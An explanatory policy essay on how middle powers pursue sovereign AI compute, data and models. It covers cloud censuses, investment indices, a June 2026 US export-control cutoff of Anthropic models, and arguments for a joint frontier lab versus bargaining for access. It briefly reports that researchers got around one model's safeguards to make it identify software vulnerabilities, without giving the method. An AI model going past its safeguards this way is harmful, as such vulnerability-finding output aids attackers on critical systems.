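# Compute and Data Sovereignty in Middle Powers: What It Costs and What It Buys in AI Safety

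## What middle powers are trying to control, and why

Sovereign AI is a government's effort to bring the computing power, models or data behind artificial intelligence under national control. Dozens of countries now have a strategy for it. American and Chinese companies make the strongest AI systems, and the United States and China hold most of the machines that build and run them. Other governments can buy access to these, try to build their own, or regulate where their citizens' data may go, and most do some of each.

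Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, uses the term "middle powers" for countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence how it develops and who governs it. The usual examples are the UK, France, Germany, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India, along with the European Union when its members act as a bloc. Chatham House also includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which makes a difference when adding up the money involved.

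Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those in Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini families. Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity that these models need, and developers use it for training and inference. Training is the long and expensive process that sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. A country can do a lot of inference on machines that could never train a frontier model.

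Most frontier developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. A bank in Osaka, for example, sends its request to the company's servers and gets a reply. By contrast, anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without asking the developer. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

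### Motives

There is no agreed definition of sovereign AI. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares two common definitions. The World Economic Forum's is based on a nation's reliance on foreign technology, while IBM's covers any organization's control over its own AI systems, which a bank could have even if its country had none. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of sovereign AI programs from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses a definition specific enough to count projects. It includes a project if a government backs it, ties it explicitly to national strategic interests, and puts material public investment into domestic compute, models or data.

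Chatham House identified six motives for such programs in governments' published strategies: national security, economic growth, better public services, advantage from the rivalry between the United States and China, alignment with national values, and domination of the frontier, which it found only in those two countries. South Korea's lead strategist wants end-to-end control of AI and freedom from the "neo-imperialism" of the US–China race. Canada's compute strategy responds to high costs and scarce capacity at home, and Indonesia's Sahabat-AI models are meant to serve the country's own languages.

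Making frontier AI less dangerous is not among the six. Officials do care about it, and several of these governments run AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. But the strategies mostly have other aims, so any safety benefit from a sovereign data center is likely to be a by-product.

### Rules for data, money for machines

Two different policies are called sovereignty. Data localization laws require data to be stored or processed inside a country, and some also ban sending it abroad. The companies that must comply and their customers bear most of the cost. With public investment in domestic compute, the government pays for data centers and supercomputers from its own budget.

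Localization is the older idea. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) connects it to what the political scientist Stephen Krasner called interdependence sovereignty, the ability of public authorities to regulate the information, goods, people and capital that cross their borders. The reasoning is that states police their physical borders and should be able to police their digital ones too.

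Storing data at home does not fully protect it from foreign governments. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data they store abroad. An American court order could therefore reach a Canadian hospital's records on a server in Montreal if an American company runs the server. As Chatham House notes, a Canadian government white paper warned in November 2025 that such foreign legal claims put the country's data sovereignty at risk. Partly for this reason, some governments now regulate who owns a server as well as where it is. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four sovereignty tiers, with stricter European ownership and localization requirements for more sensitive workloads.

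### Soil, owner, chip

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu of the Oxford Internet Institute and Aalto University, divides sovereign compute into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the firms that supply the chips. The paper includes a census of nine public cloud providers with about 70 percent of the world market. Three were American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud).

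Counting by territory gives the most generous result. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers counted 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, linked data centers. Of these, 132 had AI chips, spread across 33 countries. Twenty-four of the countries had hardware suited to training, and the other nine could only do inference. The EU had 27 of the regions, the United States 26 and China 22.

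In the census, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have data centers that are both on their own soil and owned by a domestic company. The census leaves out smaller local providers, a limitation it notes, so it probably understates what some middle powers own.

Only the United States and China have AI chips from domestic suppliers, and American designs power over 95 percent of the world's total, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which summarizes the Oxford data. China's position is weak. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026. The United States designs its chips but does not make most of them, since a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Anyone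 who could cut off TSMC's output would hold a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that so few firms or countries control that they can withhold it from everyone else. Brookings (2026) finds chokepoints throughout the supply chain, from minerals and energy to models and talent.

Two entries in the CNAS index show that a government can control compute at one level but not another. Abu Dhabi's government has a $3.54 billion "sovereign AI cloud" that keeps sensitive government data inside the emirate, but Oracle, an American company, operates it on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. France's Adastra2, a much smaller machine that cost €25 million, belongs to a French public body and runs in a French national computing center, on 112 chips from the American firm AMD. Both governments describe their purchases in terms of sovereignty or strategic autonomy, but Abu Dhabi secured only the location of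 its compute, while France secured both location and ownership.

### Where the compute is

Counting cloud regions overstates Europe's position, because a region with a few thousand chips counts the same as one with a few hundred thousand. Compute capacity is far more concentrated. CSET puts the United States' share of global AI compute at 75 percent and China's at 15 percent, which leaves 10 percent for everyone else. CNAS uses the same combined figure of 90 percent, based on a June 2025 count of large chip clusters. That count is about a year and a half old, so the figure is best read as a rough magnitude.

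Ownership of compute is at least as concentrated as its location. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Some of that compute is in middle powers, so a country can host a lot of compute while owning very little.

Stanford HAI estimates that world AI compute capacity has multiplied by 3.3 each year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. At that pace, a government that buys a cluster and then stops buying would see its share shrink by about 70 percent in a year.

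### The Sovereign AI Index

The CNAS index, first published in April 2026 and updated in August, tracks what governments are buying across 185 projects. Infrastructure (data centers, supercomputers, chip clusters and schemes that give researchers time on them) accounts for 59 percent of the projects, models for 32 percent and data for 9 percent. Infrastructure is also the category that has accelerated, with governments announcing more such projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

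Investment is concentrated in a few countries, much more so than the projects are. Ten countries account for roughly 90 percent of all disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. These totals call for caution because CNAS adds together announced ambitions, signed contracts and money already spent, and its sources often do not distinguish among them. The totals therefore count a Gulf state's pledge the same way as a European supercomputer that is already running.

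More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose at least one foreign partner, and an American company takes part in four-fifths of those, or about half of all projects. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. These figures probably understate foreign involvement, since a project that names no foreign partner may still use foreign chips. CNAS finds it hard to envision any near-term sovereign compute project outside China that uses no American technology. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between April and August, which could reflect stronger local industries or just less disclosure.

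Governments also depend on foreign models. By June 2026 they had 21 projects to train a model from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024, but none competes at the frontier. More often, they adapt an existing open-weight model to local languages and data. Of the 25 projects that disclose which model they adapted, 14 used Llama, from the American company Meta.

The American firms Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI all sell products for governments that want more control over infrastructure and data. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that these products increase domestic control, but often change the form of a country's dependence on foreign suppliers rather than end it.

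### June 2026

For years, middle powers' worry about being cut off from AI models was mostly hypothetical. That changed over nineteen days in the summer of 2026.

In early April Anthropic had given about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The program, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders patch their code before attackers had a comparable model, and within two months the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. On June 2, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would add about 150 organizations in more than fifteen countries, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems. The Financial Times obtained a list that included Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure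 in 15+ Countries*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported on June 1 that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would also join. New members first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, so it is unclear how many had the model running when the order came.

On June 9, Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive requiring Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans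 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

Commerce imposed the license requirement in response to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that weaker models already on the market could find the same vulnerabilities. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes several ways in which the legal basis was new. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and its published opinions since 2009 had held that using software remotely is not an export. One of the regulations it invoked concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the license requirement applied equally to a Danish utility.

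The cutoff had gaps that favored American companies. Cisco and the industrial-security firm Dragos told Bloomberg that they still had the older Mythos Preview, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, learned that it would not get access after all, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Anthropic did not explain how it decided who kept the preview.

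Formal exemptions began on June 26, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners". The list included more than 100 American companies, government agencies and other institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Their foreign employees and Anthropic's regained access. The controls stayed in force for every organization that the administration had not explicitly approved, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported, and every organization on the list was from the United States, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A German engineer at an approved American company could therefore use Mythos again, but an engineer at Germany's cybersecurity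 agency could not.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back for users worldwide on July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 returned only to "a set of US organizations", with talks under way about the foreign Glasswing partners. Australia, a close ally, was left without Mythos 5, as Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI but not Mythos* describes. The German broadcaster DW reported that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

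The practical damage was modest, since Fable had been on sale for three days when it was withdrawn and every other Anthropic model stayed available. But the precedent alarmed foreign governments. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that access to frontier models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, regardless of alliances, and the sequence in which access returned supports this. The directive applied to the model itself, which none of the three tests of sovereign compute covers, so a country with its own data centers, cloud company and chips would still have lost Fable on June 12.

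### What sovereignty is supposed to buy

Advocates of sovereign programs claim three gains that bear on AI safety, one of which is bargaining power. Vili Lehdonvirta, one of the Oxford researchers, has compared countries that produce compute to oil producers, whose control of a critical resource gave them outsized influence. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue more narrowly in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that a country with an important position in the supply chain gives Washington a reason not to cut it off.

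Middle powers also want access to inspect models. Lehdonvirta told TIME that if the infrastructure that trains or runs an AI system is on your territory, "then you can enforce compliance." Some governments already get such access without hosting the infrastructure. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the June release, although no middle power had any legal authority over the model at the time.

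The last is resilience, meaning that hospitals, banks and ministries keep working when a foreign company or government withdraws a service. Woodward and Rogoyski think most states can control inference, deployment, data and governance, but almost none can train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

A country can gain a good deal from sovereignty without lowering the risk that the most capable AI models help someone mount a devastating cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or that developers lose control of them. It might use its bargaining power to get cheaper chips, or rely for resilience on open-weight models that attackers can download just as easily. But Chatham House argues that shutting foreign governments and their safety institutes out of frontier models weakens the shared evidence that everyone would need in a crisis. If that is right, a middle power that can insist on access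 contributes to the safety of others as well as its own.

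## The case for building national or shared AI capacity

The argument for building AI at home rests on two premises. One is that the countries that own the best frontier models will pull away from everyone else economically and militarily. The other is that the government with authority over those models can withdraw them at short notice, as Washington did in June 2026. If both are true, a country without its own frontier model is at its supplier's mercy, and building one is worth almost any price.

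Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, set out the case for sovereign AI in *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), within days of the Fable order. The argument's premises are that AI systems become powerful enough to threaten the state's monopoly on violence, and that the American executive branch is too erratic for shared economic interests to restrain it. Leicht is himself sceptical of sovereign AI, but he thinks the conclusion follows from these premises, so sceptics can only dispute the premises. He sees growing evidence for both.

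When Reed (2026) pressed Leicht in a podcast interview on why a lead of a few months should matter so much, Leicht conceded that for now it may not. If an American company's AI finds a better material a few months early, but any factory needs two years to turn it into a product, the head start makes little difference. It matters more as production speeds up. The company could then patent the discovery, build and test the improved product, feed the results back into its AI and begin the next round before a European rival had finished the first. Economies may never move that fast, and Leicht presents the speedup as a forecast.

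The second premise looks firmer, although European writers drew opposite lessons from the events of June. In *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, Garicano and Grimm (2026) thought Washington wanted Fable offline for everyone and used export controls because they were the easiest tool, so they expected later restrictions to be better targeted. Leicht agreed about the motive but found it more alarming, arguing that nobody in Washington had seriously considered what would happen to allies. Garicano and Grimm wrote on June 14, before Commerce restored Mythos to American organizations but left foreign ones waiting, a distinction that is hard to attribute to haste. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Get over your X* argues that President Trump readily uses technological dependence as a weapon and that a successor is unlikely to behave very differently.

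### Europe's builders

On December 2, 2026, seven European countries and the European Commission launched a joint non-profit research lab, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). The French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), links AI to industrial competitiveness, scientific leadership and "democratic resilience", and justifies the joint lab by the need for resources that "no single European country or company can assemble in isolation". President Macron told business leaders in Paris that Europeans had "no other choice" than to accelerate, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

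The most prominent campaign for European digital independence is EuroStack, named after the stack of technologies, from chips through cloud computing to software and AI, that a digital service runs on. In *European Digital Independence* (2024), the innovation economist Francesca Bria based an early version of the campaign's case on the US CLOUD Act's reach into European data. The campaign's founding study, *EuroStack* (Bria, Timmers and Gernone, 2025), adds that Europe imports more than 80 percent of its digital technology. Bertelsmann Stiftung, the German foundation that published the study, estimates on its *EuroStack* page that changing this would cost around €300 billion over roughly a decade. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, defended the sum as modest beside the €1.4 trillion it cites for the "Made in China" plan of 2015–25.

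Cristina Caffarra, one of EuroStack's leading voices, is more concerned with who gets the profits. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she asks whose compute European manufacturers will run their AI on. If they form joint ventures with American labs, she expects "just more dependency, moved down a level from the cloud into the factory". She even objects to the term "middle power", which she thinks casts Europe as a supplicant before any negotiation starts.

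EuroStack concedes that Europe cannot produce a rival to the best American language models. The campaign objects that American cloud companies bundle the top models with their own computing services, so every European firm that adopts AI agents moves further onto American infrastructure. Meanwhile, European data center builders hold back because they lack the customers that American companies already have. This case for building would hold even if AI progress stalled, because it depends only on Europe's existing dependence. For the same reason, it offers little to a government that believes Leicht's first premise.

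"Building" can mean a national model that is good enough for public services, capacity that several countries share, or a joint lab that competes at the frontier.

### A national model

A model that drafts official letters or answers citizens' questions in their own language does not have to outperform Claude or GPT. The legal scholar Luca Belli argues for modest, targeted efforts of this kind in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (2026), which defines sovereignty as a country's ability to switch providers, impose conditions on them, and adapt their technology. He would put public money into national laboratories, public datasets and models for particular sectors, and he criticizes "national" systems that rest on a model someone else controls. A government that has adapted Meta's Llama can keep running its copy whatever Meta does, but it depends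 on Meta to release a better one.

South Korea has gone furthest in training its own models. Its government supports several domestic consortia and makes them compete. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites the science ministry's count of models that Epoch AI considers notable: 59 from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea, which added four more in the first half of 2026. Brookings does not think the Korean models match the leading ones.

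Near-frontier Chinese open-weight models cost almost nothing to obtain, which weakens the case for training a national one. A finance minister could fairly ask why the state should spend heavily on another general-purpose model of similar or lower quality. To justify the expense, a national model has to offer something the Chinese models lack, such as fluency in a small language, training on confidential public data, or the trust of officials who will not use a Chinese model in a tax office.

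### Modular sovereignty

Brookings recommends a shared approach called modular sovereignty. Countries would pool whatever needs scale, including large training runs, some foundation-model research, compute, testing, energy investment and carefully governed datasets. Each would keep control of applications, deployment, language and sector-specific uses. The aim is to have enough alternative capacity at enough layers of the AI stack that losing one supplier does not force a government into political concessions. Countries would not try to replace American suppliers everywhere.

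The proposal focuses on AI for factories, robots and infrastructure. American platforms are less entrenched there, and Europe, Japan and South Korea have decades of operating data from their own plants. Competing companies could use that data jointly through federated training, in which each plant trains a shared model on its own records and keeps the raw data on site. China is already a strong competitor, with 54 percent of the world's industrial-robot installations in 2024, so Brookings advises against competing on price. It suggests starting with hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where buyers may refuse a Chinese controller however cheap it is.

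The suggested starting point is Japan's Noetra, which is developing models for robotics with investment from 44 companies and organizations. But its planned cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the US government would still have leverage over it, and Noetra doesn't plan to have its model designed for robots until around fiscal year 2030.

Money is the larger difficulty. Brookings thinks a credible effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national funding instruments could plausibly supply tens of billions. The EU's plan for up to seven AI "gigafactories", very large shared data centers, has a headline budget of €30 billion. Up to €10 billion would be public money, and the rest would have to come from private investors. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reports that public bodies had committed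 only about €1 billion when bidding opened. Brookings sees more promise in government purchasing. EU public authorities buy roughly €2 trillion of goods, works and services a year, and if governments bound themselves to spend a fixed share of that on the coalition's products, companies could borrow against the orders.

Airbus grew that way, with launch customers, capital and one company responsible for delivering aircraft. Gaia-X, Europe's earlier attempt at a federated cloud, had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one party had to deliver, and it never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. A new coalition would also risk American opposition. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would bar members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group that Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined, from also belonging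 to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter, but its wording could cover a middle-power AI coalition as easily as a Chinese one.

### A joint frontier lab

Before the June cutoff, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) had proposed one big European lab, a "CERN for AI" named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together. EFAI is the closest thing to it that governments have agreed to. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that EFAI should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

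EFAI is small, with a little over €1 billion to start, including €800 million over five years from private partners such as the American chip designer AMD. Participating countries plan to contribute 100 million GPU-hours a year on public machines, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running around the clock. EFAI's backers want it to look beyond large language models, toward research that is too long-term for venture capital and too demanding for universities. Leicht thinks attempts to develop a new kind of AI are worth including in a portfolio but unlikely to succeed, because a rich lab with far more compute would probably find the new method first.

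His own version copies what already works. The core coalition would be the EU, Canada and Australia, with a standing invitation to the UK, Japan and South Korea. He doubts those three would reliably join because they depend on American security guarantees. The lab would operate like a private company under a few exceptional researchers. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with the lab, and members would commit most of their funding and infrastructure up front so that none could take its share back by leaving. Treasuries would carry most of the early risk and own the resulting company, as governments did with Airbus.

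Leicht gives the price as roughly $500 billion over four years. His items add up to $486–511 billion.

| Item | Cost | What Leicht bases it on |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | $275–300 billion | About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class, roughly the compute one major American lab has scheduled |
| Political support at home | $80 billion | His own judgment |
| Staff | $65 billion | Reported pay for top researchers at Meta, plus cash in place of stock |
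| Rented compute and repurposed public supercomputers | $25 billion | The $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays to rent one cluster |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion | About half the sector at near its current valuation |
| Grid upgrades and power plants | $10 billion | His own judgment |
| Electricity | $3 billion | His own judgment |
| Access to foreign coding agents | $3 billion | His own judgment, for the first 18 months |

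Leicht calls the whole estimate an informed guess and the staff figures speculation. He says he is no expert on chips or data centers, that those numbers "might be off by a lot", and that he trusts only their order of magnitude. The $25 billion range in the total comes entirely from the first row, so it badly understates the uncertainty. The political item, the second largest, would go to electricity subsidies, direct payments to people the project hurts, and towns that host data centers. He calls it "effectively a package of bribes" and defends its size by comparing it with what governments spent during Covid and the energy crisis.

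Some of Leicht's smaller cost estimates are inaccurate. He budgets $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, but four years of that pay comes to less than $5 billion. His $3 billion for electricity looks too low, because a site drawing the 5–6 gigawatts he describes would use that up in about a year of full operation, even at around $60 per megawatt-hour. These errors partly cancel out and have little effect on the total, which depends mainly on the cost of chips.

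The $500 billion estimate has two more important omissions. It covers only the first four years, but Leicht expects governments to keep subsidizing the lab after it has a frontier model, because it would lack the business customers that pay for American labs' next models. It also leaves out the cost of delay. Reed reports Leicht's estimate that every six months of waiting adds about $100 billion, which would put the price near $600 billion by December 2026.

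Spread evenly, the plan costs about $125 billion a year. Garicano and Grimm note that Meta would spend that much on chips in 2026 alone, more than Germany's defense budget, and by June Meta still had not caught up with the leaders. The comparison is a little unfair to the joint lab, because Meta also needs computing power to serve its many users and the lab at first would not. But the coalition would start with Mistral, Cohere and a treaty, while Meta already had researchers, data centers and revenue.

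The plan also depends on the United States, the country it is meant to guard against. The lab would need Nvidia's chips and, in its first year or two, American coding agents, which already do much of the work inside frontier labs. An American government erratic enough to justify the project would have good reason to block both. Leicht proposes that the coalition deter this by threatening to withhold its own chipmaking inputs, which he admits is a highly risky bet.

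He thinks governments' best option is still to bargain for access to American models. He proposes the joint lab as a fallback if bargaining fails, and does not recommend starting it now. He writes that some readers will take the essay as a plan and others as proof that such a lab could never work. He told 80,000 Hours, the organization behind the podcast, that probably no treasury in the world would happily buy its share today.

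### Whether second place is worth having

Chinese labs and Mistral have tried, with varying success, to be fast followers, staying a steady few months behind the frontier at a fraction of the cost. Leicht thinks this compromise solves the wrong problem and isn't worth the money whether or not Washington restricts the best models. If it does, and those models are decisive, a country with the second-best model still lacks what it needs. If Washington keeps selling them, the country could buy the best and spend its money on using them well.

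He also doubts that followers can keep following the leaders. Some train their models independently, which costs nearly as much as running a frontier lab and never gives them the best product to sell. Others spend less by studying the leaders' released models, and may train on their outputs, a technique called distillation. They could no longer copy the best systems if labs began keeping them for themselves or for the US government. Meanwhile, the leaders use private coding agents to speed up their own research, which widens the gap.

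The commercial prospects look poor as well. Garicano and Grimm argue that the second mover earns nothing in markets such as trading, litigation and competition between firms, where a slightly better result wins most of the reward. They put Mistral's reported revenue at less than 1 percent of Anthropic's. But they allow that others, including Europeans, could catch up if progress slowed.

EuroStack's reply is that most work does not need a giant general model, and that a factory may do better with a smaller one built for its own processes. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, the economist Luis Garicano (not Pieter Garicano, Grimm's co-author) and Saa-Requejo give an economic reason to worry less about owning the best model. They argue that customers can switch AI providers instantly while the labs' own suppliers are monopolists, so most of the gains will go to companies above and below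 the labs in the supply chain. A second-place developer could still earn nothing. Together, the two claims suggest that a national lab would not pay for itself, and that a country could do well out of AI without one.

Leicht's either-or also leaves out cases like June 2026, in which a supplier sells freely most of the time but occasionally withdraws a model for a few weeks or from some customers. A follower model is useful then, because a ministry can keep processing pensions on a slightly older model, although a cyberdefense team may struggle against an attacker with a better one. EuroStack rejects nearly every other concession to the American labs but accepts the idea of a shared European open-weight model behind the frontier as "insurance". Leicht grants that followers slightly weaken American companies' bargaining position and let firms train on private data without sharing it, and he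 would encourage such models through ordinary economic policy.

This kind of insurance may not require training a new model, however. Brookings suggests keeping existing open-weight models ready in case a proprietary one becomes unavailable, which requires domestic machines and people who know how to run them. Training a new European model adds protection only if Chinese and American developers stop releasing good open-weight models, or if governments decide they cannot trust the existing ones.

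## The case for relying on foreign AI and bargaining for access

Nearly every middle power already relies on foreign AI. Some argue that they should embrace this by buying the best models available and deploying them faster than anyone else. The fullest statement of this view is *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), a paper for the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. Leicht and Dean Ball, who has worked on AI policy at the White House, wrote it four months before the Fable order and Leicht's cost estimate for a joint frontier lab.

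Leicht and Ball argue that middle powers cannot decide whether or how frontier AI gets built, but could still lead in adapting it to their governments and companies. Unlike the poorest countries, they have working economies and bureaucracies for AI to transform. Leicht and Ball expect the countries that fall behind to do so in familiar ways, by taking half measures, closing their borders to the technology or waiting for a sovereign solution that never comes. On this view, a law that stops a hospital from sending records to the best available model causes a loss, even though it appears in no budget.

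There is also a security argument for relying on foreign AI. Leicht's *Import Imperatives*, published a week before the joint paper, warned that a country whose AI is weaker than its adversaries' puts itself at an unacceptable disadvantage. AI speeds up attacks, and defenders may keep pace only if they can use systems as good as the attackers'. For example, a power company trying to find the holes in its software before attackers do would get little use from a domestic model that misses them. This is the part of the adoption argument closest to AI safety.

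Leicht and Ball don't settle which contracts, technical arrangements and institutions could durably guarantee access to imported AI. They also leave open how governments will support their citizens if income shifts from wages to capital and from their own economies to the countries that build AI. That is a large concession, since it means a country could adopt AI very well and still lose much of its tax base. On May 13, 2026, thirty days before the Fable order, Leicht forecast in his blog, *Threading the Needle*, that access would soon be "scarce and selective".

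### Who keeps the gains

The economic case for relying on foreign AI assumes that much of AI's value depends on things AI companies do not own. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, divides this assumption into two claims. The first is that AI creates value only in combination with factories, physical labor, expert know-how, supplier relationships and trusted brands, whose owners may keep most of the gain. The second is that most of these are outside the United States. If both claims hold, a large part of the wealth from American AI will go to non-Americans, and access alone might be enough to keep a middle power economically relevant.

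A German toolmaker that used Claude to halve its design time would pay Anthropic for the model and keep its plant, patents and customers. Anthropic could not charge close to the full value of the time saved as long as OpenAI and Google sold similar models. Forethought adds that the producers of general-purpose technologies have often captured only a small fraction of the benefits.

Forethought calls this the optimistic case, and it is fragile because it needs several labs to stay roughly level. A single lab far in the lead could charge much more. "Outside the United States" also includes China, which installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, so much of the value American companies don't capture may never reach Japan or Germany. AI might also help Americans build the missing factories at home. Leicht answered this last objection in a February 2025 essay, arguing that the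 long history of comparative advantage makes such a takeover far from certain, especially while the United States and China are racing each other. That is a reasonable bet for a decade or so, but it gets weaker the faster AI and robots improve.

### Becoming hard to cut off

Leicht's 2025 essay also explains why being a good customer is not enough. Weavers profited from cheap machine-spun yarn until the power loom arrived. Likewise, a country that gains from buying AI early can later find that it has nothing its supplier needs. He therefore wants each middle power to find something that will stay scarce as intelligence gets cheap, and to build its economic and foreign policy around that bottleneck. His candidates include the chip supply chain (the Netherlands and Taiwan), robotics (Japan and South Korea), privileged industrial data, and manufacturing capacity (Germany and Japan, and to a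 lesser degree Italy and India). He would limit domestic compute to what crucial inference requires.

He thinks Washington would pay for this because AI multiplies the output of whatever industry uses it, so a great power's strength depends on both its AI and its industrial capacity. If China had twice America's industrial capacity, American AI would have to make each factory twice as productive as a Chinese one for the United States to draw level. If allies contributed as much capacity as the United States has, equally good AI would be enough. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* reaches a similar conclusion by looking at demand. China has a protected home market and vast production capacity, and no single Western market can give companies the sales they need to match it.

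The Trump administration made an offer along these lines when it announced Pax Silica in December 2025. According to Leicht's *Forging a Pax Silica*, allies would get access to American software and AI infrastructure in return for chipmaking, critical minerals and advanced production. In his interview with Reed, Leicht called alliance-wide integration, with each side doing what it is good at, the best outcome available, though he saw many forces working against it.

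Forethought lists other things to trade. A government could host secure data centers for American labs in return for guaranteed access, which would also give the labs more bargaining power with their own government. It could put public money into the labs, or back American foreign policy. Using a lot of American AI also helps, because a lab would lose more revenue if it had to cut the country off. Forethought also proposes measures that few governments would consider today. It argues that middle powers should be credibly willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if Washington refuses them access, and might eventually insist on being able to disable American data centers if Washington broke the deal. It is hard to imagine any American president accepting the second idea. Forethought includes it because a United States with overwhelmingly powerful AI might no longer need the allies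 it had made promises to, which it sees as a real problem for the whole strategy.

Not every country has something to withhold. In the interview as published by 80,000 Hours, Reed remarked to Leicht that the plan looks fairly easy for Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands, and asked what everyone else should do. Leicht suggested various narrow measures, depending on the country. *The Future’s Not Set*, by the blogger guywj, proposes that middle powers pool their bargaining power and negotiate for access together. If the coalition succeeds, it saves the $500 billion that Leicht's joint lab would cost, and if it collapses, its members have had inexpensive practice for a bigger project. Like other cartels, the coalition would be vulnerable to defection. The Netherlands would have to risk ASML's business so that Canada or Italy could keep access to foreign models, and Washington could offer the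 Dutch a better deal on their own.

### Chatham House's four routes

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for sovereign AI strategies but treats dependence on American and Chinese technology as unavoidable. The four routes it sets out are ways of managing that dependence.

A country can specialize in one or two segments of the supply chain until others cannot do without it. The model is ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print advanced chips. A country can also lose its specialty to a foreign buyer, as Britain did when Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. Britain took the sale as a compliment at the time, but Chatham House now counts it as a major strategic loss. Chatham House wants governments to have the power to block such takeovers and to negotiate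 deals in which a frontier lab guarantees long-term access in exchange for a country's specialty. However, a government can override a company's guarantee. In June 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department overrode Anthropic's offer of Mythos to foreign organizations within ten days.

A country that aligns commits fully to one superpower in return for access, preferential treatment and lower costs. The United Arab Emirates did so as the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data center initiative, and used its capital, energy and location to get good terms. Chatham House warns that aligning is a bet on one superpower staying willing and able to supply. A country that aligns also takes on its patron's standards and loses access to the rival's technology. Chatham House advises such countries to write down the conditions under which either side may suspend the arrangement, and to keep enough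 experts at home to evaluate foreign systems and plan an exit.

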